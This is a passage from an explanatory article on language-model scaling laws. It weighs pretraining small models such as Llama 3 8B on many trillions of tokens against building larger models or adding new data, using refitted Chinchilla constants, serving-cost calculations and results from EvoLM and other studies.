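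Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI found out why in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They recovered 240 of the original runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. One clue to the problem was a suspiciously narrow confidence interval, from 0.454 to 0.455. Justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had run somewhat more than 400. Hoffmann's team later confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early. The original paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which made the problem worse by increasing the data term by about 14% at a trillion tokens.

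The refit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the compute-optimal amount of training data is now 164 billion tokens, or 20.5 per parameter. Because α and β are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the compute budget.

### An 8-billion-parameter model from 1 to 30 trillion tokens

With the published constants, the size term for a model the size of Llama 3 8B is 0.175 nats throughout training. The data term falls from 0.179 nats at one trillion tokens to 0.148 at two trillion, 0.084 at 15 trillion and 0.069 at 30 trillion. The table shows how much the loss falls with each doubling of tokens.

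| Tokens (trillions) | Fall in loss, 2022 constants (nats) | Fall per extra trillion, 2022 constants | Fall in loss, 2024 refit (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.019 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| 7.5 to 15 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| 15 to 30 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.007 |

According to the published constants, doubling the tokens from 15 to 30 trillion lowers the loss by a little less than half as much as doubling them from one to two trillion, and it takes 15 times as many extra tokens. The gain per extra trillion is therefore about one thirtieth as large. A fall of 0.015 nats means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability about 1.5% higher than before, for example 0.203 instead of 0.2.

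The refit leaves the size term almost unchanged, at 0.173, but gives a much smaller data term that shrinks faster, by 22% per doubling. The gain from one to two trillion tokens falls to 0.019 nats, and the gain from 15 to 30 trillion falls to 0.007. After 15 trillion tokens, unlimited further training would lower the loss by another 0.084 nats with the published constants but by only 0.032 with the refit. With either set of constants, most of the remaining avoidable loss is in the size term, which only a larger model can reduce.

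### How far the fits reach

Neither version is reliable to the third decimal place for runs this long. Hoffmann's models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens, so a 15-trillion-token run is 30 times as long as the longest of theirs. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) counts at most 341 tokens per parameter in Hoffmann's data. Llama 3 8B trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter.

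When every run in a study has the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the size term and the data term shrink together, so a fit can't separate their effects on the loss. Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 small models and found that fits with varied ratios predicted unseen runs better in 97% of comparisons. Of the 24 published studies they checked, 13 had too little variety in their ratios to separate the two terms well. Hoffmann's runs had enough, which gives some support for the formula within the range they covered.

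Outside the range of the data, many different curves remain possible. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs, including the Chinchilla data and Meta's runs for Llama 3, and fitted the formula in the usual way. They then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. When they extended these fits to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. All these forecasts assumed 20 tokens per parameter, and a forecast for Llama 3 8B has to extrapolate to a higher ratio as well.

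Forecasts do miss by margins this large in practice. *Meta Models* (2026) tested a Chinchilla formula on 88 runs from the Marin project. Fitted to the 81 runs that used the least compute, the formula mispredicted the loss of the other seven by 0.149 nats on average. That error is larger than the total improvement the published constants predict for an 8-billion-parameter model between one and 15 trillion tokens, which is 0.095 nats. The Marin team's own earlier forecast missed by only 0.018 nats, so large errors are avoidable, but even 0.018 is about as much as doubling the tokens would lower the loss.

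### Fits to heavily overtrained models

In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. The loss kept falling, even for the 150-million-parameter model at 10,000 tokens per parameter, but more slowly than a formula fitted to runs of ordinary length would predict. As the team added longer runs to the fit, the predicted curves became flatter.

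The correction is large. With the constants that Sardana and colleagues fitted to runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter, doubling the training data from 15 to 30 trillion tokens would lower an 8-billion-parameter model's loss by 0.043 nats. With the constants fitted to all their runs, the loss would fall by 0.015 nats. Both figures are approximate because the published exponents have only two decimals. Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025), in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, likewise found that they needed some overtrained models in the data to get an accurate formula. None of Sardana and colleagues' fits matched their smallest model well, and they suspect that the formula is too rigid to cover small and large models at once.

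Meta researchers have since proposed a more flexible one. In Hoffmann's formula, an extra trillion tokens lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this against 404 runs from an earlier study and found that it fails. Extra tokens lower the loss more in a larger model. They therefore added one exponent, k, which ties the two terms together:

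loss = E + (A/N^α + B/T^β)^k.

With k = 1 this is Hoffmann's formula. Videau and colleagues estimated k = 0.41 from the earlier runs and 0.31 from 134 runs of their own. They then fitted several formulas to the earlier runs that used less compute and predicted the results of those that used the most. For overtrained models, with 56 to 158 tokens per parameter, the average error was 1.9% for Hoffmann's formula and 0.4% for the new one.

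The new formula predicts that returns fall faster for an overtrained model. Once the size term dominates the bracket, each doubling of tokens gains up to 35% less than the previous one on the team's own runs, compared with 19% less when they fitted Hoffmann's formula to the same data. Their constants imply that an 8-billion-parameter model's loss falls by roughly 0.036 nats between one and two trillion tokens, and by 0.008 between 15 and 30 trillion. On Hoffmann's original measurements, though, the extra exponent k was much closer to 1 and hardly improved the predictions, so the strength of the effect seems to depend on the data and the training recipe.

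The floor E is the least certain part of every fit. For the 404 earlier runs, it was 0.45 in Hoffmann's formula and 0.03 in the new one. In *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), two formulas fitted to the same 117 runs on program code gave floors of about 0.2 and zero. Videau and colleagues explain that none of their runs came close enough to the floor to show where it is. Within the range of the data, a lower floor combined with a term that shrinks more slowly can fit about equally well.

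Four of these sets of constants (Hoffmann's, the refit, the full Sardana fit and the one from Meta's own runs) predict that going from 15 to 30 trillion tokens improves the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model by about 0.007 to 0.015 nats. Their agreement to within roughly a factor of two is encouraging, but they rest on only three separate sets of runs, because the refit reuses Hoffmann's. None of those sets included a run of 15 trillion tokens.

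### From loss to test scores

A fall of 0.01 nats means little to someone choosing a model, so researchers have tried to translate loss into test scores. Gadre and colleagues did this with 104 models of 0.011 to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three web-text datasets at 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They found that a model's average error over 17 tasks follows a power law in its perplexity:

average error = ε − k × perplexity^(−γ).

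Here ε is the error of a very poor model, and k and γ are fitted constants (this k is unrelated to the exponent in Meta's formula). As perplexity falls, the subtracted term grows and the error drops. The researchers combined this with a version of Hoffmann's formula to predict loss from the numbers of parameters and tokens, and then error from loss.

Their hardest test was a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 tokens per parameter, which is 32 times the compute-optimal number. They predicted its loss to within 0.7% from runs that used 300 times less compute, and its average error to within 3.6% from runs that used somewhat more compute than those. The formula still held at this level of overtraining, at least in a small model.

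An error of 0.7% is good for a forecast of the final loss, but it is too large to measure how much the last doubling reduced that loss. If the loss was between 2 and 3 nats, 0.7% is 0.014 to 0.021 nats. According to the refit, one further doubling would lower that model's loss by 0.020 nats.

The link to test scores is also less reliable than the headline figures suggest. Gadre and colleagues predicted a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error to within 0.05%, but when they left one 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit, the prediction was off by 10.6%. On HellaSwag alone, it was off by 26% to 82%, depending on the training data. The 17 tasks also exclude tests such as MMLU, on which small models barely beat guessing. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data on many tasks and found a close fit to a straight line, after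 the usual transformations, in only 39% of cases.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, cites evidence that the link between loss and scores seems to hold across changes of scale, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. Marin 8B and Apertus 8B both changed their data several times, so there is no reason to expect their scores to follow the loss closely.

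Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and modelled accuracy directly. The Apple team ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens. For an accuracy Q, corrected for random guessing where the test is multiple choice, they used

−log Q = A/N^α + B/T^β.

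The formula has no floor on error, so it predicts that a very large model trained on unlimited text would score 100%. For a model of fixed size, more text can reduce only the data part to zero, and the size part still limits the score. On held-out runs, which included all those at 160 tokens per parameter, the formula's predictions were off by 1.8 points on average. Marin 8B gained about that much on MMLU per doubling of training tokens, so this method also cannot show how much a late doubling improves the score.

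### Why some scores flatten early and others late

Accuracy on many tests follows an S-shaped curve as training grows, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses such a curve to convert loss into accuracy. The same 0.015-nat fall in loss can therefore add several times as many points on a test in the steep middle of its curve as on one near the top.

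The highest achievable benchmark score is often below 100%, because some benchmarks contain ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys. Krajewski and colleagues suggest a version of their formula with a lower maximum to allow for this. A model that already answers nearly every sound question has little left to gain, even while its loss keeps falling. Scores on tests of school science and everyday scenes probably flatten early for this reason and because of the limit set by the model's size.

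Scores on tests of rare facts should flatten later. Suppose a fact about an obscure court case appears once in every trillion tokens. A model trained on one trillion tokens is exposed to it once, and a model trained on 15 trillion about 15 times. If learning the fact takes five or ten exposures, nearly all the benefit comes after the first few trillion tokens. Extra tokens add nothing for common facts, which appear thousands of times in the first trillion. Scores on a test that mixes both will keep rising for a long time as the model learns rarer and rarer facts. That would fit the slow late gains on MMLU, though a small model may also run out of room to store rare facts, and extra tokens would not help with that.

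### Straight lines against power laws

Meta reported log-linear progress up to 15 trillion tokens, meaning that each doubling of the tokens added the same amount. In Hoffmann's formula, each doubling adds less than the one before, but the two are almost the same over this range.

For the 8-billion-parameter model with the published constants, the loss falls by 0.095 nats over the 3.9 doublings between one and 15 trillion tokens, an average of 0.024 per doubling. The best straight line through loss against doublings stays within 0.005 nats of the curve, about 0.2% of the loss, and within 0.004 with the refit. If MMLU rose in proportion to the fall in loss, at Marin's rate of 1.6 points per doubling, the line and the curve would differ by at most about 0.3 points. A change of test set-up moved MMLU scores by ten times as much.

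The scores could also rise in a straight line even if the loss follows the curve exactly. Gadre's power law and the 47 models of Sardana and colleagues both suggest that accuracy rises more per nat as the loss gets lower, which partly offsets the shrinking gains in loss. The gain in loss per doubling roughly halves over this range, so keeping the points per doubling constant would require the points gained per nat to double while the loss falls by only about 0.1 nats.

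A straight-line fall in loss up to 15 trillion tokens is therefore not evidence against the formula, and it does not show that the next doubling will reduce the loss as much as the last. Between 15 and 30 trillion tokens, the loss would fall by another 0.024 nats if it followed the straight line and by 0.015 if it followed the formula's curve. The line also can't continue indefinitely, because by about 160 trillion tokens it would fall below the lowest loss that the published constants allow for a model with 8 billion parameters, even with unlimited training.

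## The case for pretraining small models for longer

Supporters of long pretraining accept that each additional trillion tokens improves a model less than the one before. They think the late gains are still worth paying for, because a developer pays for training once, but running the model costs money every time it answers. Training on more tokens improves a model without making its answers more expensive, as adding parameters would.

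### Llama 3 and the "undertrained" models

The view that small models should be pretrained for longer spread with Llama 3. In its announcement of 18 April 2024, Meta put the compute-optimal amount of text for the 8-billion-parameter model at about 200 billion tokens, and reported that the model was still improving log-linearly at 15 trillion, 75 times as much. Meta did not publish the curves or name the measure of performance, so outsiders can't check how closely the improvement followed a log-linear trend.

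Long training was also unusually cheap for Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the 405-billion-parameter flagship was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the company had to collect and filter that much text anyway. The flagship took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train and the 8-billion-parameter model took under 2% as many, so stopping the smaller model early would have saved little by comparison. Long training is harder to justify for a developer who trains only an 8-billion-parameter model, because that model alone has to justify the full cost of the data.

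Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, pointed out in a post on the day of the release that the compute-optimal rule identifies where training is most efficient but doesn't measure how good a model could eventually become. He thought most models in use might need 100 to 1,000 times more training tokens to converge, and hoped other companies would release more small models trained for a long time, according to The Decoder's *Current LLMs "undertrained by a factor of maybe 100-1000X or more"*.

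The fitted formulas for pretraining loss support Karpathy on convergence, but they also suggest that a model very far from convergence in tokens can be fairly close to it in loss. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,500 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion would lower its loss by 0.061 nats with Hoffmann's published constants and by 0.026 with Epoch AI's refit. Doubling the parameters and keeping the 15 trillion tokens would lower the loss by about 0.037 nats with either set of constants, and would take twice the compute instead of a hundred times. These numbers are rough, because nobody has trained a model on anything near 1,500 trillion tokens.

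### Open models with 28 to 38 trillion tokens

Other developers lengthened their runs. By Epoch AI's count, LG's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE models were pretrained on 6.5 trillion tokens in December 2024 and 14 trillion in July 2025.

Liquid AI, a company that builds models for phones and laptops, has gone much further. Its *LFM2.5 2.6B Base* gives a training budget of 34 trillion tokens for 2.69 billion parameters, or about 12,600 tokens per parameter. The company also released new versions of two older models after much longer pretraining, described in *LFM2.5-350M* and *LFM2.5-8B-A1B*. The second is a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active for each token.

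| | 350-million-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens, old and new version | 10 and 28 trillion | 12 and 38 trillion |
| Knowledge | 19.3 to 20.0 (MMLU-Pro) | 7.3 to 8.7 (AA-Omniscience accuracy) |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 18.2 to 40.7 | 26.0 to 56.5 |
| Using software tools (BFCLv3) | 23.0 to 44.1 | 45.1 to 64.4 |

The large improvements are in skills that fine-tuning teaches, and Liquid AI scaled up reinforcement learning at the same time. It also made the 8-billion-parameter model always write out its reasoning before answering, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the extra pretraining.

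Knowledge scores are a fairer test of pretraining, and they rose by about one point in each model, after 18 trillion extra tokens in one and 26 trillion in the other. This may slightly understate the larger model's gain, because Liquid AI trained it to decline questions beyond its reliable knowledge, so it probably got fewer answers right by guessing. Liquid AI attributes small models' hallucinations partly to their limited capacity for knowledge.

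Within the same family, model size mattered far more than additional tokens. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM2.5* reports an MMLU-Pro score of 44.4 for a 1.2-billion-parameter model, also trained on 28 trillion tokens. That is 24 points more than the 350-million-parameter model scored, with about 3.4 times the parameters. Almost tripling the smaller model's training tokens added 0.7 points.

Supporters of long training can point to the same 1.2-billion-parameter model. It beat Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B by 1.4 points on MMLU-Pro and 4 points on GPQA, and it scored more than twice as high on MMLU-Pro as Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The companies used different data and fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of token count, but it does show that a small model with very long training can match a somewhat larger one.

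### Training costs and serving costs

Sardana and colleagues, then at the company Databricks, worked out when long training pays for itself. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, against 6 in training, where the algorithm must also compute a gradient for every parameter. With N parameters, T training tokens and S tokens served over the model's lifetime, the total cost is

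total operations = 6NT + 2NS.

A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train, the same as a model with 16 billion parameters trained on 7.5 trillion tokens. With Hoffmann's published constants, the larger model has the lower predicted loss, 1.930 against 1.949. But it needs 32 billion operations for every served token, twice as many as the smaller model.

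| Tokens served (trillions) | Total for 8 billion parameters (10²⁴ operations) | Total for 16 billion parameters (10²⁴ operations) | Extra cost of the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 18% |
| 45 | 1.44 | 2.16 | 50% |
| 100 | 2.32 | 3.92 | 69% |

Serving uses as much compute as training when 2NS equals 6NT, which happens when S is three times T. For the smaller model, that is 45 trillion served tokens. A service that handles a billion tokens a day would take 123 years to serve that many, and one that handles 100 billion a day would take about 15 months.

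The larger model is also better, though, so the table doesn't show which is the better value. Sardana and colleagues address this by comparing models with equal loss. With the published constants, the 8-billion-parameter model would need about 37 trillion training tokens to match the larger one. Training on the additional 22 trillion would cost as much as the smaller model saves over about 65 trillion served tokens. If it serves more than that, the smaller model is cheaper for the same quality.

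This result depends heavily on the constants. With Epoch AI's refit, the smaller model would need about 5,800 trillion tokens to catch up, and a model with fewer than about 7.5 billion parameters could never catch up. With the constants that Sardana and colleagues fitted to all 47 of their own models, the smaller model would need a few hundred trillion. They calculated their savings with Hoffmann's constants, which are the most favorable of the three to small models.

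They also looked for a critical size below which no amount of text can make up for having too few parameters, an idea they credit to Harm de Vries. They found no sign of it in their long runs, but a loss that is still falling may be approaching a floor, and Hoffmann's formula includes a floor for every model size.

### The best size for a given demand

Serving shifts the compute-optimal balance between the size term and the data term. Adding 1% more parameters raises the whole bill by 1%, while adding 1% more training tokens raises only the training part. The lowest total cost for a given loss now comes where

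α × (size term) = β × (data term) × (1 + S/3T).

With no serving, S is zero and the old rule returns. As S grows, the best model gets smaller and trains for longer.

The equation can also be solved for the demand that would justify a given model. With the published constants, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens is the cheapest choice if the model will serve about 69 trillion tokens. With the refitted constants, the figure is about 190 trillion. Developers have to estimate this demand before training begins, which is especially hard for an open model because anyone can download and run it. Most of the saving from an open model also goes to people other than the developer who paid for the training.

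Counting operations probably understates the case for training small models longer, because serving uses hardware less efficiently than training. A model reads a prompt all at once but writes its answer one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip idle. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips reach 50% of their peak speed in training and 1% when writing answers. At the rental prices they used, a written token costs about as much as six training tokens, and the cost of serving the 8-billion-parameter model exceeds the cost of training it after roughly 3 trillion tokens instead of 45 trillion.

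One of their examples starts from a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters that will serve about 5 trillion tokens. The most compute-efficient replacement has 16.4 billion parameters and uses 16% fewer operations than the original. The cheapest replacement has 8.6 billion parameters, is trained on 12.1 trillion tokens, and costs 58% less. That is about 1,400 training tokens per parameter, fairly close to the ratio for Llama 3 8B.

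The 1% assumption accounts for much of that gap, and a busy server that answers many requests at once can do better. Liquid AI measured its 8-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model writing 18,500 tokens per second on a single data-centre chip, or 1.6 billion a day. The saving for a popular service probably lies between the two estimates.

Two Llama models roughly match the worked example. Llama 2 70B took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations to train on 2 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 8B took 7.2 × 10²³ on 15 trillion. In a leaderboard comparison in Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3*, Llama 2 70B averaged 18.3 despite its older data and recipe, against 13.4 for Llama 3 8B and 8.7 for Llama 2 7B. However, the 70B model needs almost nine times as many operations per token as the 8B. Small models may do relatively better on MMLU, since Interconnects' *Llama 3* notes that open models' scores on it largely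 tracked their total training compute.

On a phone or laptop, memory often limits the size of the model. Liquid AI's 8-billion-parameter model runs in less than 6 gigabytes of memory on a laptop, and its 350-million-parameter model has run in 56 megabytes on an iPhone 13 Mini. If a model twice the size doesn't fit, any further gain has to come from longer training, better data or fine-tuning. Liquid AI also argues that local models change what people build, because an agent can use millions of tokens in the background without a per-token charge.

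### Several answers to each question

A model can answer the same question several times, and a program or a person can keep the answer that works. Roberts and colleagues asked how this practice changes the best split between parameters and tokens. They call a question solved if at least one of k answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

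A model that succeeds 20% of the time has a 59% chance of at least one success in four independent attempts. A model half its size uses half as much compute per attempt, so it can make eight attempts with the same compute. If it succeeds 15% of the time, the extra attempts give it a 73% chance of at least one success.

The calculation uses separate compute budgets for training and inference. Training takes 6NT operations, as before, and writing k answers takes 2Nk operations per answer token. For a fixed inference budget per answer token, the number of attempts is that budget divided by 2N. Roberts and colleagues set the budget for their long-range forecasts at 140 billion operations, which allows one attempt by a 70-billion-parameter model or almost nine by an 8-billion-parameter model.

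Roberts and colleagues made the forecast in two ways. One adds a term for the number of attempts, G/k^γ, to Hoffmann's loss formula. The other predicts accuracy directly and allows for questions of different difficulty. Suppose a model always answers half the questions correctly and always fails the rest. More attempts would never help it, but a formula that used only its average success rate of 50% would give it a 97% chance of success with five attempts. Roberts's team therefore estimated the whole distribution of success rates and how it shifts with the loss.

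They fitted both versions to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on about 50 million to 120 billion tokens. In both, the best choice was a much smaller model trained for much longer than the compute-optimal rule prescribes, and the difference was larger in the accuracy version. If developers kept to the compute-optimal sizes, more training compute sometimes made results worse, because a larger model could make fewer attempts with the same compute for answering.

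The team tested the forecasts by fitting them to 85 existing models and predicting the results of new, heavily overtrained ones. (The paper gives the number of new models as 21 in one place and 16 in another.) The loss forecasts were off by 2.8% on average and the accuracy forecasts by 8.4%, and both were somewhat too optimistic. Each new model completed a learning-rate schedule set for its own training length, so these comparisons avoid the distortion that unfinished checkpoints cause.

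All models in the table have the same budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations for training and 2 billion operations per answer token. Scores are the share of questions solved in at least one attempt, and model sizes are in brackets.

| Task | Best overtrained model | Compute-optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 49.9% (37 million) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
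| Simple facts | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| School science (ARC Easy) | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |

The overtrained models also scored higher on the other four tasks. On LAMBADA, the smaller model had about 115 billion training tokens and 27 attempts, while the larger one had about 9 billion tokens and two attempts. The ARC Easy scores are very low because the models had to produce the exact answer without a list of options, and a doubling from 0.07% is weak evidence about models that people would use.

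The method also assumes that recognising a correct answer takes no work. That is reasonable for a program with automatic tests or a sum with a known result. For a legal question with 27 different answers, finding the right one may be most of the work, and the cost model leaves that work out.

### Small gains and small test models

Doubling a 15-trillion-token run lowers the loss by only 0.007 to 0.015 nats, which is a fair objection to long pretraining. The objection is weaker when a model can make repeated attempts, because these can magnify a small improvement. If a model's success rate per attempt rises from 10% to 11%, its chance of solving the problem in ten attempts rises from 65% to 69%. The effect disappears on easier questions, where a model with a 50% success rate already solves the problem within ten attempts 99.9% of the time. Longer pretraining should therefore help most on hard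 tasks whose answers are easy to check.

Mixture-of-experts models are a harder problem for the argument. The serving formula includes only active parameters, so a developer can add many inactive ones and raise the model's capacity with little extra computation per answer. In a data centre with plenty of memory, this removes much of the reason to keep a model small. It helps less on a phone, which has to store all the parameters.

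The evidence for very long training also comes mostly from very small models. Sardana and colleagues reached 10,000 tokens per parameter only with 150 million parameters. Their 2.5-billion-parameter model stopped at 500, and their largest, with 6 billion parameters, stopped at 20, so it wasn't overtrained. Roberts and colleagues used no model larger than 901 million parameters, but extended their forecasts to 10²⁵ operations, about 390,000 times their largest training budget.

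Llama 3 8B took about 28,000 times as much compute as the largest runs of Roberts and colleagues, so forecasts of success over several attempts are unlikely to hold at that scale. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested how well smaller models predict the results of Pythia 12B. The forecasts became reliable only when the largest model in the fit was within a factor of roughly 100 to 300 of the target's compute. The results of Roberts and colleagues make a good case that repeated attempts favour smaller models with longer training, but a developer can't use them to work out how many trillion tokens to train an 8-billion-parameter model on.

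### What happens after fine-tuning

Most of the cost argument relies on pretraining loss as a measure of quality, but people mostly use fine-tuned models. If long pretraining makes fine-tuning less effective, a lower pretraining loss could be worth less than it seems, or nothing.

Roberts and colleagues tested this on three of their tasks. They gave every model supervised fine-tuning for six passes through the training questions, then compared the best overtrained and compute-optimal models under the same two budgets. The overtrained models still did better on all three. The best overtrained model solved 66.8% of SciQ, a set of science questions with supporting passages, against 57.6% for the compute-optimal model. On ARC Easy the scores were 8.2% and 3.4%.

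The overtrained model's relative advantage on SciQ shrank after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it solved more than five times as many questions as the compute-optimal model (1.2% against 0.22%), but afterwards it solved only about 16% more. Across the three tasks, the best number of tokens per parameter was also somewhat lower after fine-tuning than for the base models, though still well above the compute-optimal level. Roberts and colleagues see this as consistent with the finding by Springer and colleagues that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

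The comparison shows that, after fine-tuning, a small model with many pretraining tokens and many attempts can outperform a larger model with few of both. But a model of the same small size with fewer pretraining tokens might have done better still.

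## The case for larger models and new data once gains slow

More tokens keep improving a small model, but after 15 trillion tokens, another doubling lowers an 8-billion-parameter model's loss by only about a hundredth of a nat. Some developers would therefore rather use the compute for more parameters or better text.

Some of the best-controlled evidence comes from EvoLM, a set of more than 100 small models that Qi and colleagues trained from scratch. Each model completed its own learning-rate schedule. They also fine-tuned the models, a step most scaling studies leave out.

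### EvoLM before and after fine-tuning

EvoLM's base models, trained on the educational web pages in FineWeb-Edu, stopped improving much after about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. The 1-billion-parameter model averaged 51.9% on six multiple-choice tests after 80 billion tokens and 52.5% after 320 billion.

Qi and colleagues then continued pretraining on 42 billion more tokens of mathematics and 8 billion of the original kind of web text, which they included to limit forgetting. They followed this with supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 mathematics examples, then reinforcement learning on another 100,000 problems, with a reward for each correct final answer.

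Each model wrote 16 answers to every question, and the table gives the share of questions on which its most common answer was right. "Other reasoning" covers code, logic puzzles, tables and common-sense questions, none of which the fine-tuning data targeted.

| Parameters | Web tokens | Mathematics after SFT | Mathematics after RL | Other reasoning after SFT | Other reasoning after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
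| 1 billion | 80 billion | 14.1 | 21.4 | 24.6 | 31.0 |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 14.2 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 31.6 |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 16.1 | 25.0 | 24.8 | 29.9 |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 13.2 | 20.0 | 23.4 | 29.6 |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 26.4 | 34.8 | 26.0 | 33.2 |

Increasing the smaller model's web text from 80 to 320 billion tokens raised its mathematics score by 2.0 points after supervised fine-tuning and by 3.6 after reinforcement learning. Its score on other reasoning fell by about a point after reinforcement learning. Qi and colleagues see this drop as consistent with catastrophic overtraining, but it is small.

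The larger model did no better than the smaller one at 80 billion tokens, but at 160 billion it was 12 points ahead in mathematics after both stages. Qi and colleagues infer that extra parameters help only once the pretraining text reaches the point of saturation. A simpler explanation, suggested by their training settings, is that the 4-billion model had not trained for enough steps at 80 billion tokens. It used a lower learning rate and batches twice as large, so it took about 38,000 steps, against 76,000 for the 1-billion model. It also had a lower base score, 50.2% against 51.9%, despite having four times the parameters and the same text. Hoffmann's formula predicts a lower loss for the 4-billion model on 80 billion tokens than for the 1-billion model on 320 billion, which takes the same compute, but in the experiment the smaller model did better. If the 4-billion model was undertrained,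 as seems probable, the comparison at 160 billion tokens is the fairer test of size, and it strongly favours the larger model in mathematics.

Outside mathematics, the larger model's lead at 160 billion tokens was only 0.4 points after supervised fine-tuning and 1.6 after reinforcement learning. Extra parameters helped most in mathematics, the subject that the later training covered.

New data made a bigger difference than either. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the 1-billion model with and without the extra mathematics text and tested it on a cleaned-up version of GSM8K, this time with a single answer per question. The model scored 6.0% without the text and 19.3% with 50 billion tokens of it. Replacing 8 billion of those tokens with ordinary web text raised the score to 21.0%, but smaller and larger shares of web text gave 16.2% and 15.2%. This uneven pattern suggests that differences of a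 few points may be chance, though the gain from adding mathematics text is much larger than that. Fifty billion tokens of mathematics text improved mathematics performance far more than 240 billion extra tokens of general web text, though the benefit levelled off after about 32 billion.

### Why EvoLM levelled off so early

EvoLM's scores flattened at less than a tenth of the ratio at which Meta reported that Llama 3 8B was still improving. Part of the explanation is the tests. The six-test average combines tests that were still rising with others that barely moved:

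| 1-billion-parameter model | HellaSwag | Winogrande | ARC Easy | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion tokens | 51.1 | 53.6 | 62.7 | 51.9 |
| 160 billion tokens | 52.3 | 54.0 | 63.1 | 52.3 |
| 320 billion tokens | 53.9 | 53.5 | 62.3 | 52.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 9 trillion tokens | 63.7 | 60.5 | 60.5 | 55.3 |

HellaSwag scores were still rising by more than a point per doubling. Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out which of two people or things a sentence refers to, stayed close to 50%, the score expected from guessing. OpenBookQA, another of the six tests, has only 500 questions, so its scores can move by two points by chance.

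Hoffmann's formula implies that the loss was also still falling, by about 0.04 to 0.05 nats over the last doubling. That is several times more than an 8-billion-parameter model would gain from training beyond 15 trillion tokens. The model was still getting better at predicting text, but its test scores improved little.

The EvoLM model's narrow training data probably mattered too. Llama 3.2 1B beat it by ten points on HellaSwag and seven on Winogrande, which both draw on everyday situations, but lost to it on ARC Easy, a school science test that suits a model trained on educational web pages. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B and training the result to imitate larger models, so the comparison overstates the benefit of the extra tokens. Even so, Llama 3.2 1B averaged only 2.8 points higher with 28 times as many tokens.

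Finally, a ratio of 160 tokens per parameter amounts to 160 billion tokens for EvoLM's 1-billion-parameter model and 1.3 trillion for an 8-billion-parameter one, which therefore has eight times as many chances to learn a rare fact. Saturation on these six tests is a poor guide to when an 8-billion-parameter model stops learning law or medicine. It is better evidence that small models soon stop improving on common-sense tests.

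Adding parameters raised the same six-test average much more than adding tokens. Llama 3.2 3B scored 63.6%, 8 points more than the 1B model trained on the same number of tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3 4B scored 65.2% and the 1.7B version 57.3%, both after training on 36 trillion tokens.

### What a further gain would take

Hoffmann's formula gives a rough price for the next improvement. With the published constants, unlimited text beyond 15 trillion tokens would lower an 8-billion-parameter model's loss by 0.084 nats, so it could never repeat the 0.095 nats gained since the first trillion. A larger model could. To lower the loss by another 0.095 nats with the same 15 trillion tokens, the size term has to fall from 0.175 to 0.079. That takes about ten times the parameters:

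(0.175 ÷ 0.079)^(1/0.34) ≈ 10.

The table also shows what half that gain would require, and repeats both calculations with Epoch AI's refit, in which the first 15 trillion tokens contribute less.

| Constants | Further fall in loss | Tokens needed at 8 billion parameters | Parameters needed at 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published (2022) | 0.048 (half the earlier gain) | 300 trillion | 20 billion |
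| Published (2022) | 0.095 (the whole gain) | unreachable | 82 billion |
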